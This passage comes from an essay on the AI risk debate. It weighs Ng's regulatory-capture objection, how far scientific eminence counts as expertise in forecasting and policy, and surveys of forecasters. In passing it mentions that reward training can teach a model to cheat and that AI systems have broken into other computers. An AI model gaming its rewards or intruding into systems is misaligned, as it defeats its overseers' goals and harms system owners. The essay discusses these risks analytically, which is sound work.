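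Ng's account fits some of the policy proposals. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that companies should stop releasing more of the largest open models, and SB 1047 might have discouraged such releases. The account fits the companies' lobbying much less well. Companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors would have had several chances to support them, but much of the industry opposed SB 1047, OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code.

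Company leaders have since become more open to restraint. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (September 2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all backing calls to slow AI down, perhaps for selfish reasons, since a slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead. But Samrat X and Sharma also warned that dismissing the danger because of who is describing it could be catastrophic.

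The main weakness of Ng's objection is that a company's motive can't show that its claims are false, though it is a good reason to check them and to look closely at the rules the company proposes. The motive also can't explain the warnings of academics with nothing to sell, or of Geoffrey Hinton, who gave up a job at Google. Some academics on each side of this dispute have financial ties, including Ng, who has founded and invested in AI companies.

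Sceptics can take this argument further by testing companies' claims. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues questioned one such claim in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916* (May 2026) and used it to argue for independent evaluation. Such testing is useful whether a company is exaggerating what its model can do or playing down the risks.

### Is eminence in AI the same as expertise in risk?

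A Turing Award recognises contributions to computing, not the ability to predict the future or write good laws. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and they cite research showing that experts often forecast badly in their own fields.

Famous researchers on both sides of the debate have made wrong predictions about their own field. In 2016 Hinton overestimated AI when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals still need radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun underestimated AI when he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly about a year later.

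More recent forecasts are no more stable. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts were revising their expectations and that some thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Frequent revisions can be a good sign, since people should change their minds when the evidence changes, but they also mean that a legislator should not rely on any one scientist's predicted date.

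Professional forecasters are an obvious alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys AI experts alongside "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title through accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. Its experts gave, on average, a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, according to *Introducing LEAP*. One commenter argued that the institute had misreported what these answers meant. Superforecasters built their records on questions that had answers within months or a few years, and no one, including them, has a record of predicting human extinction.

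Policy is another separate skill. A machine learning researcher can explain why training a model to earn rewards might teach it to cheat, but whether licensing would prevent this better than liability is as much a question for lawyers and economists as for computer scientists. Russell recognised this when he told a senator to ask a law professor about copyright.

The charge of speaking outside one's expertise therefore applies to critics of the warnings as well as to those who issue them. LeCun's Turing Award gives him no more authority on human extinction than Hinton and Bengio get from theirs, and Ng is no more an expert on competition policy than Bengio is on arms control. Narayanan and Kapoor study how societies use technology, so they have a better claim to expertise on how quickly AI will spread, but a weaker one on how it will behave once it has spread.

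Field found the same gap inside computer science. Most machine learning researchers in his survey knew little about safety research, and the safety researchers knew less about some areas of machine learning. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares this to the difference between a software developer and a cybersecurity expert. Specialists don't always take a measured view of the risk they study, though, and Yampolskiy himself puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%.

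Scientific standing matters most when a claim is technical and people can later check it. In 2023 Bengio and Russell warned senators about AI systems that break into other computers, and they were right. That is a good reason to listen to their next warning about what AI systems might do, but a much weaker reason to adopt their licensing proposals, which need other evidence.
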